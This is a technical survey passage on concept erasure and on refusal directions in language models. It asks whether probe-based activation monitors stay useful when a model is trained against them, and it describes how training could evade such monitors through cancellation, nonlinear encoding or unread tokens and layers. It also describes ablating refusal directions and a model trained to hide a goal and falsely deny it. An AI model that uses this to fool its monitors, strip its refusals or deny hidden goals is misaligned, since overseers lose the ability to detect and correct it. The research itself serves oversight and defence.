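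Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection removing the difference of means, Δ, gives the linear guarding for which INLP needs several rounds. They also found that most of INLP's 35 rounds on word vectors were unnecessary, because after the first eight, random projections performed about as well as further INLP rounds.

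LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, also removes the whole difference between the means, but it changes the activations as little as possible. For two classes their formula reduces to

r(x) = x − (a·(x − μ)) Δ, with a = Σ⁻¹Δ / (Δ·Σ⁻¹Δ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector a points along the best least-squares classifier. LEACE thus uses the classifier to estimate how much of the property an activation contains, and then subtracts that amount along Δ.

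| Method | Direction that sets the amount | Direction subtracted | Gap left in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | The classifier's | The classifier's | 2.88 |
| Projection on the class means | Δ | Δ | 0 |
| LEACE | The classifier's | Δ | 0 |

Gender matters little for predicting professions, so the small loss of accuracy in BERT does not show that erasing a property the model needs would do as little harm. In a harder test, Belrose and colleagues erased each word's part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well BERT still filled in missing words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information. Erasure with LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11.

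So at many layers, BERT could work almost normally even when no linear probe at that layer could detect part of speech. At such a layer, E(k), which measures how much evasion harms performance on the rest of the training objective, stays low for any number of linear probes. Later layers may recover the erased information. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), an erased quantity was nearly as readable after one attention step as it had been before the erasure. These results apply to erasing a property at one layer, not at every layer.

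### What equal means leave readable

The theorem concerns convex losses, which measure something different from AUROC. Suppose every harmless response scores 0 on a probe, three quarters of the toxic responses score 1, and the rest score −3. Both classes have a mean score of 0, but a random toxic response outscores a random harmless one 75% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold at 0.5 catches 75% of the toxic responses with no false alarms. A probe fitted earlier may therefore still work after the class means become equal.

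He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* and add that the guarantee is much stronger for a probe fitted afterwards. With a strictly convex loss such as logistic loss, the best fit gives every example the same score, so its AUROC on the fitting data is exactly 0.5. They applied LEACE to the vectors that four image models compute for photographs of celebrities' faces, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE and averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces. The excess over 0.5 comes from estimation error, because sample means never match the true means exactly. The squared error grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples.

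Equal means over a whole dataset can also hide unequal means within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues gave the example of biographies in which gender is unpredictable overall but still predictable among nurses. The same could happen with a monitor if toxicity raised the first entry of the activation by 1 in answers about politics and lowered it by 1 in answers about sport. With equal numbers of each, the overall difference in means would be zero, but separate probes for politics and sport would both work.

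He and colleagues found this effect in hospital X-rays. They used LEACE to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a linear classifier could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.606. Estimation error explains only part of this, because when they fitted LEACE to the classifier's test images, the AUROC was still 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. A version of LEACE that equalises the means within each group, by removing up to two directions instead of one, lowered these figures to 0.502 and 0.483.

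This partly restores the case for reading more directions. If a developer fits separate probes for separate kinds of request, removing one difference of means no longer blinds them all. Blinding the probes for ten kinds of request could require removing as many as ten directions. This advantage depends on the behaviour itself looking different from one kind of request to another, so ten probes fitted to random samples of the same data do not have it.

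In *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, Johansson (2024) shows that cross-validating on an erased dataset can mislead if researchers fitted the projection on the whole dataset. Once the class means coincide, holding out one example shifts the mean of its own class slightly away from it, so a nearest-mean classifier assigns it to the opposite class. Accuracy falls below chance, and in some cases Johansson could reconstruct the original labels by grouping the least similar examples. Fitting the projection on separate data avoids the effect. A refitted probe that scores far below 0.5 is therefore more likely to indicate a faulty test than a successful erasure.

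### Reading a plane instead of a line

The theorem's largest gap is that it covers only linear probes. For example, toxic responses could have activations at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point. Both class means are (0, 0), so toxicity is linearly guarded. For any weights w, the toxic scores are ±(w₁ + w₂) and the harmless scores are ±(w₁ − w₂). Both sets are symmetric about zero, so every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

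The product x₁x₂ separates the classes perfectly: it is 1 for every toxic response and −1 for every harmless one. A subspace monitor can compute it from two directions, u₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and u₂ = (1, −1)/√2, since

(u₁·x)² − (u₂·x)² = 2x₁x₂

The extra direction helps here only because the monitor combines the two readings in the right way. The sum of their squares, (u₁·x)² + (u₂·x)², equals 2 at all four points, so a monitor that used it couldn't tell them apart.

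The any-probe rule works too, because taking a maximum is nonlinear. One probe along u₁ with its threshold at 1 fires at (1, 1), and another along −u₁ with the same threshold fires at (−1, −1). Neither fires on a harmless response. But logistic regression on the toxic and harmless labels alone would not produce these two probes, because its best fit has weights of zero. A developer would have to fit the two probes jointly, or first split the toxic responses into two groups.

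Real activations contain information that nonlinear probes can recover but linear probes can't. After R-LACE removed one direction from the GloVe vectors, linear classifiers predicted gender at chance level, but two kinds of nonlinear classifier were still more than 90% accurate. After 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network reached 85.0% accuracy. In the experiment with celebrity faces, linear probes scored at most 0.554 on new data, while small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

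Differences in spread are one source of this information. In the four-point example, the two classes have the same mean, but the toxic responses vary along u₁ and the harmless ones along u₂. *MANCE* (2026) describes a correction for such cases, applied after LEACE has aligned the means. The correction compares the covariance matrices of the two classes and removes the two directions along which they differ most. In the example those directions are u₁ and u₂, so it would delete the entire plane. Removing only u₁ would leave the classes distinguishable, because the toxic responses would all move to the origin while the harmless ones stayed √2 away.

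### Erasing a property from nonlinear classifiers

Kernels are one way to extend linear erasure. A kernel measures the similarity between two activations, and a classifier that uses a kernel is equivalent to a linear classifier on a longer list of features. For a quadratic kernel, the list includes products such as x₁x₂. The classes in the four-point example have different means on x₁x₂, so linear erasure applied to these features can remove the difference.

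In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied R-LACE in such expanded spaces and trained a network to translate the results back into ordinary vectors. Before erasure, classifiers with the same kernel predicted gender from GloVe vectors with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, they averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. Other classifiers could still recover gender. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a matching classifier reached only 59% accuracy, but a polynomial classifier with different settings reached 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% regardless of the kernel used for erasure.

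*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that linear erasure in an expanded space guards only against linear classifiers in that space, so a classifier that computes other features can still detect the concept. Removing all the quadratic information has a similar weakness. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) derives a formula for this removal and applies it to image datasets. Simple feedforward networks learned more slowly from the altered images, but more sophisticated architectures learned to use higher-order information about the labels that the erasure had introduced.

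Better results come from matching the whole distribution of the activations in each class, instead of only the means. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looked for a projection after which the two distributions are as similar as possible. On GloVe vectors, keeping 125 dimensions left nonlinear classifiers with 51.8% accuracy on gender, close to chance. On the biographies, they had to discard most of BERT's 768 dimensions:

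| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy (chance 53.5%) | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

R-LACE had to remove one dimension to defeat linear classifiers, but this method removed more than 600 to keep nonlinear classifiers near chance, and the vectors lost much of their usefulness for other purposes. If evading a nonlinear monitor required this much damage, the argument for subspace monitors would be strong.

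The damage comes partly from restricting the change to a projection, however. Akbari and colleagues instead transform the vectors gradually with a sequence of small neural networks. Each network reduces a measure of dependence that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when the vectors and the property are statistically independent. Their method brought nonlinear classifiers close to chance on all three of their datasets, while the best earlier methods left them 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. It works best when it also uses labels for the task the vectors must support. With those labels, it erased gender from the DeepSeek 7-billion-parameter chat model's vectors for the biographies and only mildly reduced profession accuracy. Accuracy fell more with BERT's vectors, which suggests to Akbari and colleagues that gender and profession are more separate in the vectors of more capable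 models.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) report a still better trade-off without task labels in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder to compress each vector into a code independent of the property, and a decoder to rebuild the vector from the code and the property's label. They prove that if the code is exactly independent and the reconstruction is exact, no classifier of any kind can recover the property from the code, and the code keeps everything else. The proof assumes that the rest of the vector's content is already independent of the property. This is doubtful for toxicity, since toxic answers also differ from harmless ones in topic and tone.

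In all these experiments, researchers altered the language model's vectors but kept its weights fixed. Training against a monitor changes the model itself, and the ordinary training objective rewards keeping whatever is useful, much as the task labels do for Akbari and colleagues. Evading a nonlinear monitor through training could therefore do less damage than the figures for projections suggest. Belrose and colleagues suspect that hiding a property from every possible nonlinear classifier would destroy other information, unless one knew in detail how the data arose. They also leave open whether gradient-based training would respond to a ban on linear information by encoding the property entirely nonlinearly. A model that did so would keep the behaviour, but every linear probe at the layer would fail.

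### Silencing a fixed set of probes

Gradient pressure only requires the classifier used in training to fail, which takes much less than erasing the information. In INLP's first round on BERT, removing the direction of a classifier with 99.32% accuracy makes that classifier useless, but a new classifier fitted to the altered vectors reaches 98.98%. Similarly, when Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT itself against a gender classifier, that classifier ended up near chance accuracy, while new ones still recovered gender.

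A frozen probe's penalty λ·p(x) depends on the activation only through the probe's score. Its derivative with respect to the activation is

λ p(x)(1 − p(x)) w

which points along w and shrinks towards zero as the predicted probability p(x) falls. Once the score is low, there is almost no pressure left to remove whatever other probes could read. The theorem establishes that a change which defeats all newly fitted linear probes exists, and limits how large it has to be. It does not imply that training will make that change.

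How close training comes to blinding every linear probe at a layer depends partly on how the developer fitted the probe. Suppose again that the class means differ by (3, 4), and that training moves the toxic activations straight back along the probe's direction until the probe's gap is zero. If the probe points along (0, 1), the toxic activations move by 4 and a gap of 3 remains along (1, 0). If the probe is the normalised difference of means, (0.6, 0.8), they move by 5 and no gap remains for any linear probe. Real training may not follow the gradient at a single layer this closely, because it adjusts weights that many activations depend on. Still, pressure on a difference-of-means probe pushes directly towards closing the gap between the class means, which would blind the other linear probes too.

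The number of probes matters in a similar way. Take k probes with equal margins m and a common cosine c, and an additional probe that has the same cosine with each of them but played no part in training. The shortest displacement that silences the k probes also lowers the additional probe's score, by

m · kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

At a cosine of 0.25 between probes, silencing one probe lowers the unused probe's score by 0.25m. Silencing ten lowers it by 0.77m, because the displacement runs mostly along the component the probes share. Training against more linear probes at one layer can therefore make evasion require a larger displacement, but also leave the developer with fewer working probes to detect it.

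## How many directions carry a property: evidence from steering

A developer who fits ten probes doesn't know whether the model carries the monitored property along ten directions or along one that all ten probes partly pick up. Steering helps tell these cases apart. A researcher changes the model's activations along a chosen direction while the model runs and observes the effect on its behaviour. If several directions each control the behaviour, that supports the premise that several directions carry the property. If changing one leaves the others unchanged, that supports the premise that suppressing some readings leaves the rest usable. Most of this research concerns refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests.

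### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction, the difference between its mean activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

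Removing a direction s of length one means replacing each activation x with x − (s·x)s. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that this form of steering is a special case of LEACE, the erasure method that changes the activations as little as possible. If the activations have mean zero and their covariance matrix is the identity, the vector a in the two-class LEACE formula, r(x) = x − (a·(x − μ))Δ, equals Δ/‖Δ‖², and the formula becomes

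r(x) = x − (Δ·x)Δ/‖Δ‖² = x − (s·x)s, with s = Δ/‖Δ‖

Real activations don't meet these two conditions, so removing s usually changes the activations more than LEACE would. Removing s still makes the class means equal, so the property becomes linearly guarded at that layer.

This limits what the 2024 experiments can establish about the number of directions, because removing one direction can be enough to stop refusals even when the model uses many. In the earlier example with 100 informative entries, removing Δ closed all the gaps at once. A model that based its refusals on all 100 entries would therefore stop refusing, just as a model that read a single direction would.

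### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to look for other directions that control refusal. They required two properties of such a direction:

- Monotonic scaling: the more of the direction they add to the activations, the more likely the model is to refuse.
- Surgical ablation: removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, and leaves its behaviour on harmless requests alone.

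They then searched for whole regions of directions with these properties. Take k perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_k of length one. The cone they generate contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_k b_k, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

and it is a concept cone if all its directions have both properties. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a plane, the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. The weights cannot be negative, because adding −b₁ would push the model away from refusing.

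Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested the effect of removing each direction. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the dimension grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, particularly in small models, and in Gemma 2 2B the weakest samples became much less effective at five dimensions. Larger models supported larger cones, possibly because they have more room for distinct directions. An activation has 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

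Inducing refusal by adding each of several directions is weak evidence that the model reads more than one of them. Suppose a model refuses whenever v·x exceeds a threshold, where x is the activation and v is a single direction. Five mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with v. Adding any of the five raises v·x, so all five would induce refusal. Removing directions is more informative. If the activation lies along v, removing one of the five lowers v·x by only a fifth, which should leave many refusals in place. Removing a direction from the cones often suppressed refusal much more than that, which is hard to explain if the model reads only v, although a fall of a fifth could be enough to prevent refusal of requests close to the threshold.

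Properties other than refusal can also have cones. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. They searched for cones whose removal would make a model give the wrong answer to true statements. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched, averaged over directions sampled from each cone.

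| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The larger models again support more dimensions. But a forced choice between two words is easier to flip than a free answer, so these figures probably overstate how strongly each direction controls what the model treats as true.

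### Perpendicular directions that depend on each other

If u and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation leaves its reading along u exactly as it was:

u·(x − (v·x)v) = u·x

Removing one direction from an activation leaves the reading along a perpendicular direction unchanged at that layer, but it can change the reading at later layers. Suppose the next layer adds the first entry of the activation to the second, so that (2, 1) becomes (2, 3). If a researcher removes the first direction beforehand, the activation is (0, 1) and the next layer leaves it unchanged. The reading along the second direction is then 1 instead of 3.

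Wollschläger and colleagues found this in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, then removed one of the two and tracked the other through all the layers on 128 harmful instructions. Whichever direction they removed, the activations in later layers aligned less with the other. Two perpendicular probes can therefore stop firing together, even though the geometry at one layer suggests that they are separate checks.

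They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Write x_ℓ for the activation at layer ℓ in an ordinary run, and x_ℓ⁽⁻ᵛ⁾ for the activation at the same layer when v has been removed there and at every earlier layer. Directions u and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each of them,

cos(x_ℓ, u) = cos(x_ℓ⁽⁻ᵛ⁾, u) and cos(x_ℓ, v) = cos(x_ℓ⁽⁻ᵘ⁾, v)

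The condition concerns how strongly the activations express each direction, a proxy for how the model uses it. Wollschläger and colleagues penalised the squared differences between these cosines over the first 90% of the layers during the search, so the directions they found satisfy the condition approximately.

The search yielded five refusal directions in addition to the difference of means, each independent of it and of the directions found earlier. Removing any of the five affected refusal more than removing a random direction did, but the later ones had weaker effects. Either the search becomes harder as the constraints accumulate, or a model has only a limited number of independent refusal directions.

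Removing these directions together provides the best evidence that they belong to different mechanisms. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect of removal grew with each added direction, and with four or more it exceeded the effect of removing the difference of means. Combining differences of means from several layers brought no such gain. Wollschläger and colleagues caution that they optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

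These results support the premise that suppressing some directions leaves others readable, but only for directions that a search has selected for independence. Probes fitted to random samples of the same data may not be independent. The experiments also kept the model's weights fixed, whereas training could change the weights in a way that suppresses all five directions together.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

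Models also decline harmless requests, such as questions that lack necessary details or ask for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means vector for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these vectors ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and averaged about 0.55.

Sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories. Directions for the same category, computed from separate samples of 32 refused and 32 benign prompts, had average cosines above 0.95. The ten toxicity probes of Wehner and Fritz had an average cosine of only 0.25. The two results come from different models, properties and methods, and directions fitted by logistic regression can vary much more between samples than those computed as a difference of means. A low cosine between logistic probes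 may therefore reflect the fitting method more than the number of directions in the model.

The category directions differ, but steering along them had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. The table shows five of the directions in Gemma 2 9B. "General safety" is the direction Joad and colleagues fitted to a broad set of harmful requests, and "humanising" requests treat the model as a person.

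| Steering direction | Cosine with general safety | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Most common reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 0.73 | 100% | 100% | Safety (88%) |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 100% | 100% | Safety (72%) |
| Unsupported requests | 0.30 | 98% | 97% | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Humanising requests | 0.23 | 100% | 97% | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 92% | 94% | Missing information (76%) |

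Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control over whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how it phrases the refusal. But at these strengths the model refuses almost everything, so there is little room for refusal rates to differ between directions. In one of their tests of weaker steering on Llama 3 8B, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 44% to between 46% and 60%, depending on the direction, and refusals of benign prompts rose from 26% to between 30% and 34%. The directions still had similar effects at that setting, but less uniformly so.

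Results from removing directions were more mixed. With a safety direction removed, Gemma refused 15% or fewer of the safety and policy requests it had previously declined, but it still refused 34% to 45% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, humanising or beyond its abilities. In a test pool that mixed all the categories, no single category's direction accounted for more than about 14% of Gemma's refusals, while a direction fitted to examples from all the categories accounted for 81%. The safety directions accounted for surprisingly few refusals in this pool given the earlier result, which may depend on the particular examples used to fit each direction.

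To look for shared parts, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best distinguished refused prompts from answered ones. Any two lists shared at least 731 features at each of the three layers they examined. Part of this overlap may arise because ten of the 11 categories were compared with the same pool of benign prompts. Even if the category means and the benign mean were scattered independently with equal spread, subtracting the same benign mean from each category mean would give directions with pairwise cosines of about 0.5.

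### More directions in larger models

The search for cones requires many runs of the model forwards and backwards. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, describes a method that takes seconds on a laptop instead of hours. It fits a nonlinear classifier f that separates activations on harmful requests from activations on harmless ones, and averages the products of its gradients:

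M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. For a linear probe the gradient is w everywhere, so M = wwᵀ and there is only one. A classifier whose output cannot be computed from a single reading has several. A developer could use the same calculation to find how many directions a subspace monitor actually relies on.

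Winninger measured how often models gave harmful answers after the removal of one, three or five of these directions. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Unchanged | Difference of means removed | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

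A single direction accounts for most refusals in the smallest model but few in the two largest. Removing the difference-of-means direction should make the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests equal at the layer where it was computed, yet the two largest models still refused nearly all the harmful requests. Their refusals may depend on nonlinear features, on other layers, or on differences between kinds of request that the overall means hide. Even five directions explain little of the refusal in the 14-billion-parameter model, and Winninger doesn't rule out that the method failed.

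The extra directions do not form a cone in the sense of Wollschläger and colleagues. When Winninger added each direction to the activations of Qwen 3 8B, the leading one made the model refuse harmless requests. The second did so on some sentences but soon made the output incoherent, and the remaining three had little or no effect. Removing only the other directions, and not the leading one, also worked much less well. These results are hard to measure precisely, since the two language models that judged the answers agreed only 84% of the time.

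### Several mechanisms or one

If steering along several directions affects refusal through a single mechanism, training can stop every probe from firing by suppressing that mechanism, whereas several mechanisms would require several changes.

Removing directions is a better test than adding them of whether a model uses one mechanism or several. The main evidence for a single mechanism is that adding different directions has similar effects, but any direction with a positive component along a shared direction v would have such an effect, whether or not the model also uses the rest of that direction. The evidence from removal favours more than one mechanism. The effects of removing independent directions accumulate, and removing a safety direction only partly eliminates refusals of incomplete or unanswerable requests.

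In the most plausible account, which combines the two, refusal has a large shared component and several smaller ones that matter more for some requests or models than for others. The shared component makes extra probes less useful. If 11 probes had equal margins m and the average cosine of Joad and colleagues' directions, a change of about 1.3m could stop all of them from firing, compared with 3.3m if the probes were perpendicular. The smaller components would remain after that change, and a monitor could still use them if it had probes for what is specific to each category.

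### Directions that predict and directions the model uses

A probe can predict a property from signals that the model does not use. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examined mathematics and programming questions that have no answer. The main direction of difference between answerable and unanswerable questions separated new examples with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.93. Yet a subspace of ten such directions contained only 2.0% to 3.4% of the squared length of the model's safety-refusal direction. This overlap is larger than a random direction would have, but it means that a model can contain clear evidence that a question is unanswerable with little connection between that evidence and refusal.

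There is a general reason why the best direction for prediction differs from the best one for steering. Let W be the covariance matrix of the activations within each class and Δ the difference between the class means. If both classes vary in the same way and follow a normal distribution, the best linear probe is w = W⁻¹Δ. The overall covariance is Σ = W + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ, where π is the share of positive examples. Therefore

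Σw = Δ + π(1 − π)(Δ·W⁻¹Δ)Δ

which is a multiple of Δ. When the probe's score goes up, the activations on average move along Δ and not along w. Pushing them along w moves them in a way that the property itself does not.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the two extremes in three models. They adjusted the steering strengths so that every direction disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences equally. The best probes for truthfulness and for positive sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. When used for steering, however, the best probe for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment the two had similar steering effects, but directions between them steered better than either. In 59 of 60 combinations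 of layer, model and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar split for models facing contradictory instructions. The direction that best separated the cases reached a steering success of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition, whereas the average of several probes reached 0.530. Sometimes none of the directions tested works, as in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026). That paper describes a signal that predicts, before the model answers, whether the answer will be correct. In small tests, adding directions chosen in seven ways produced no consistent change in correctness.

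A monitor that nobody trains against only needs to predict the property, so it can read directions the model doesn't use. Under training pressure, these directions are the easiest to strip of the monitor's signal. Changing them doesn't hurt the model's performance, so E(k), the amount by which evasion worsens the rest of the training objective, stays near zero however many of them the monitor reads. A monitor in the training objective should therefore read directions that also pass a steering test, even if this lowers its AUROC. The model may still stop using those directions during training, since later layers can learn to get the same information elsewhere.

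The monitor also has to read the right property. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for the harmfulness of a request and for refusing it. Some prompts suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A monitor meant to catch harmful requests should read the harmfulness direction, because activation along the refusal direction can be low for such prompts.

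### Training can change the number of directions

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while someone disturbs its internal activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that it concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama 2 7B. They had hypothesized that it would spread refusal over more directions, so that no single disturbance could remove it. To test this, they took the differences between the model's activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and calculated how much of the variance each principal direction explained.

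| Version of Llama 2 7B | Leading direction | Next direction | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Adversarial training on input embeddings | 44% | 5% | 49% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated the difference in two directions. The second became four times as important as in the ordinary model, so refusal is less one-dimensional, but less of it lies outside the two leading directions. With its own difference of means removed, the model still refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the ordinary model and 38% for the model trained on perturbed embeddings. The gap between 17% and 20% is within the margin of error. The 38% rate is clearly higher, and the two leading directions explain the least in that model.

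These disturbances differ from a penalty on a monitor's score, and the result comes from one model. Still, it is a reason to repeat the steering tests after training, because the number of directions that carry a property may have changed.

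## Whether reading several layers adds independent checks

A monitor can also use one probe at each of several layers. This helps only if a change that stops one probe from firing leaves the others working, which depends on how the model computes each layer's activation from the previous one.

### How an early change travels

A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes an output from that activation, and from the activations of earlier tokens, and adds the output to it. If x₀ is the starting activation and f_j is the output of layer j, the activation at layer ℓ is a running sum:

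x_ℓ = x₀ + f₀ + f₁ + … + f_(ℓ−1)

A vector δ that training adds near the start therefore stays in the sum at every later layer. Suppose the activation starts at (2, 1) and the next two layers add (1, 0) and (0, 2), which gives (3, 1) and then (3, 3). With δ = (−1.5, 0), the three activations become (0.5, 1), (1.5, 1) and (1.5, 3). A probe that reads the first entry scores 1.5 lower at all three depths.

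This assumes that the layers' outputs stay the same. But later layers compute their outputs from the changed activation, so they may restore what δ removed or reduce it further. An attention step in the astronomy model restored most of an erased quantity. Removing one refusal direction, however, weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, which is why representational independence is defined over several layers.

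If the outputs stay the same, six probes at six layers place the same conditions on δ as six probes at one layer would. If every probe has the same margin m, the shortest early change that stops all six from firing has length 2.45m when their directions are perpendicular, but only 1.31m when every pair has a cosine of 0.5. Probes for a signal that an early layer writes and later layers leave alone would tend to point in similar directions, so a shorter early change could stop all of them from firing.

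### What must appear before the output

The model still has to produce its behaviour from those later activations. *LEACE* points out that a model's output cannot contain more information about a property than the activations it is computed from. If the output depends on the property, the activations at every layer, taken over all tokens, must contain that information in some form.

For linear probes, the running sum gives a more specific condition. Let Δ₀ be the gap between the average toxic and the average harmless activation at the start, and let g_j be the gap between the average outputs of layer j on the two kinds of response. The gap at layer ℓ is then

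Δ_ℓ = Δ₀ + g₀ + g₁ + … + g_(ℓ−1)

By the erasure theorem, toxicity is linearly guarded at layer ℓ exactly when Δ_ℓ = 0. Training can make the gap zero at a single monitored layer by cancellation. If the gap is (3, 4), the layer just before the monitor can add (−3, −4) to toxic activations and the layer just after can add (3, 4) back, provided that earlier tokens or some nonlinear trace still indicate which responses are toxic. Cancellation does not work against probes at every layer, because all the gaps are zero only if Δ₀ = 0 and every g_j = 0, meaning that no layer writes anything that differs on average between toxic and harmless responses.

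A practical monitor reads only a few layers and often a single token, which gives training more ways to hide a property from it. The model could represent the property only at tokens the monitor doesn't read, or only after the last monitored layer. It could also encode the property in a nonlinear form that the probes miss.

The argument also covers only properties that the output depends on, and deception may not be one of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny having any hidden goal. The model has no such goal for users on the free tier, so the same denial is true for them. The model can therefore produce the denial without representing whether it is false. It did represent something of the kind, since a probe separated its false denials from honest answers with an AUROC of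 0.997, compared with 0.745 for the denials on the free tier. But training against that probe might remove the signal at every layer without changing the denial. By contrast, the model can't recommend Bird Labs only to enterprise customers unless information about the customer's tier reaches the output.

### Erasing a property at every layer

How much does it cost to hide a property that the model does use? The best available estimate comes from concept scrubbing, a procedure in *LEACE* that applies least-squares erasure throughout a model:

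1. Collect the activations that enter the first layer and fit an eraser that makes the property linearly guarded there.
2. Apply the eraser, and run the layer on the erased activations.
3. Fit a new eraser to the activations that result, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

The order of erasure matters because erasing a property at one layer changes all later activations, so erasers fitted to the unmodified model may no longer remove the property completely. INLP is unsuitable for erasing at several layers because it deletes so many dimensions that the model's output becomes gibberish.

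Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from seven language models, three from Meta's LLaMA family and four from EleutherAI's Pythia family. They applied an eraser to the normalised input of each layer, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and as many to measure the effect. The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text with the model's predictions. A lower loss is better. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

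| Model | Unchanged | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

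When part of speech was erased at every layer, LLaMA 7B lost 47% of its advantage over the frequency predictor, and LLaMA 30B lost 59%. Erasing equally many random directions did almost no harm, so the damage doesn't come merely from removing dimensions. In BERT, erasing part of speech at a single layer often did little harm. The comparison is rough because BERT is a different kind of model with a different task. It still suggests that hiding a property at every layer can greatly reduce performance even when hiding it at one layer barely does, which is the strongest reason to spread probes over several depths.

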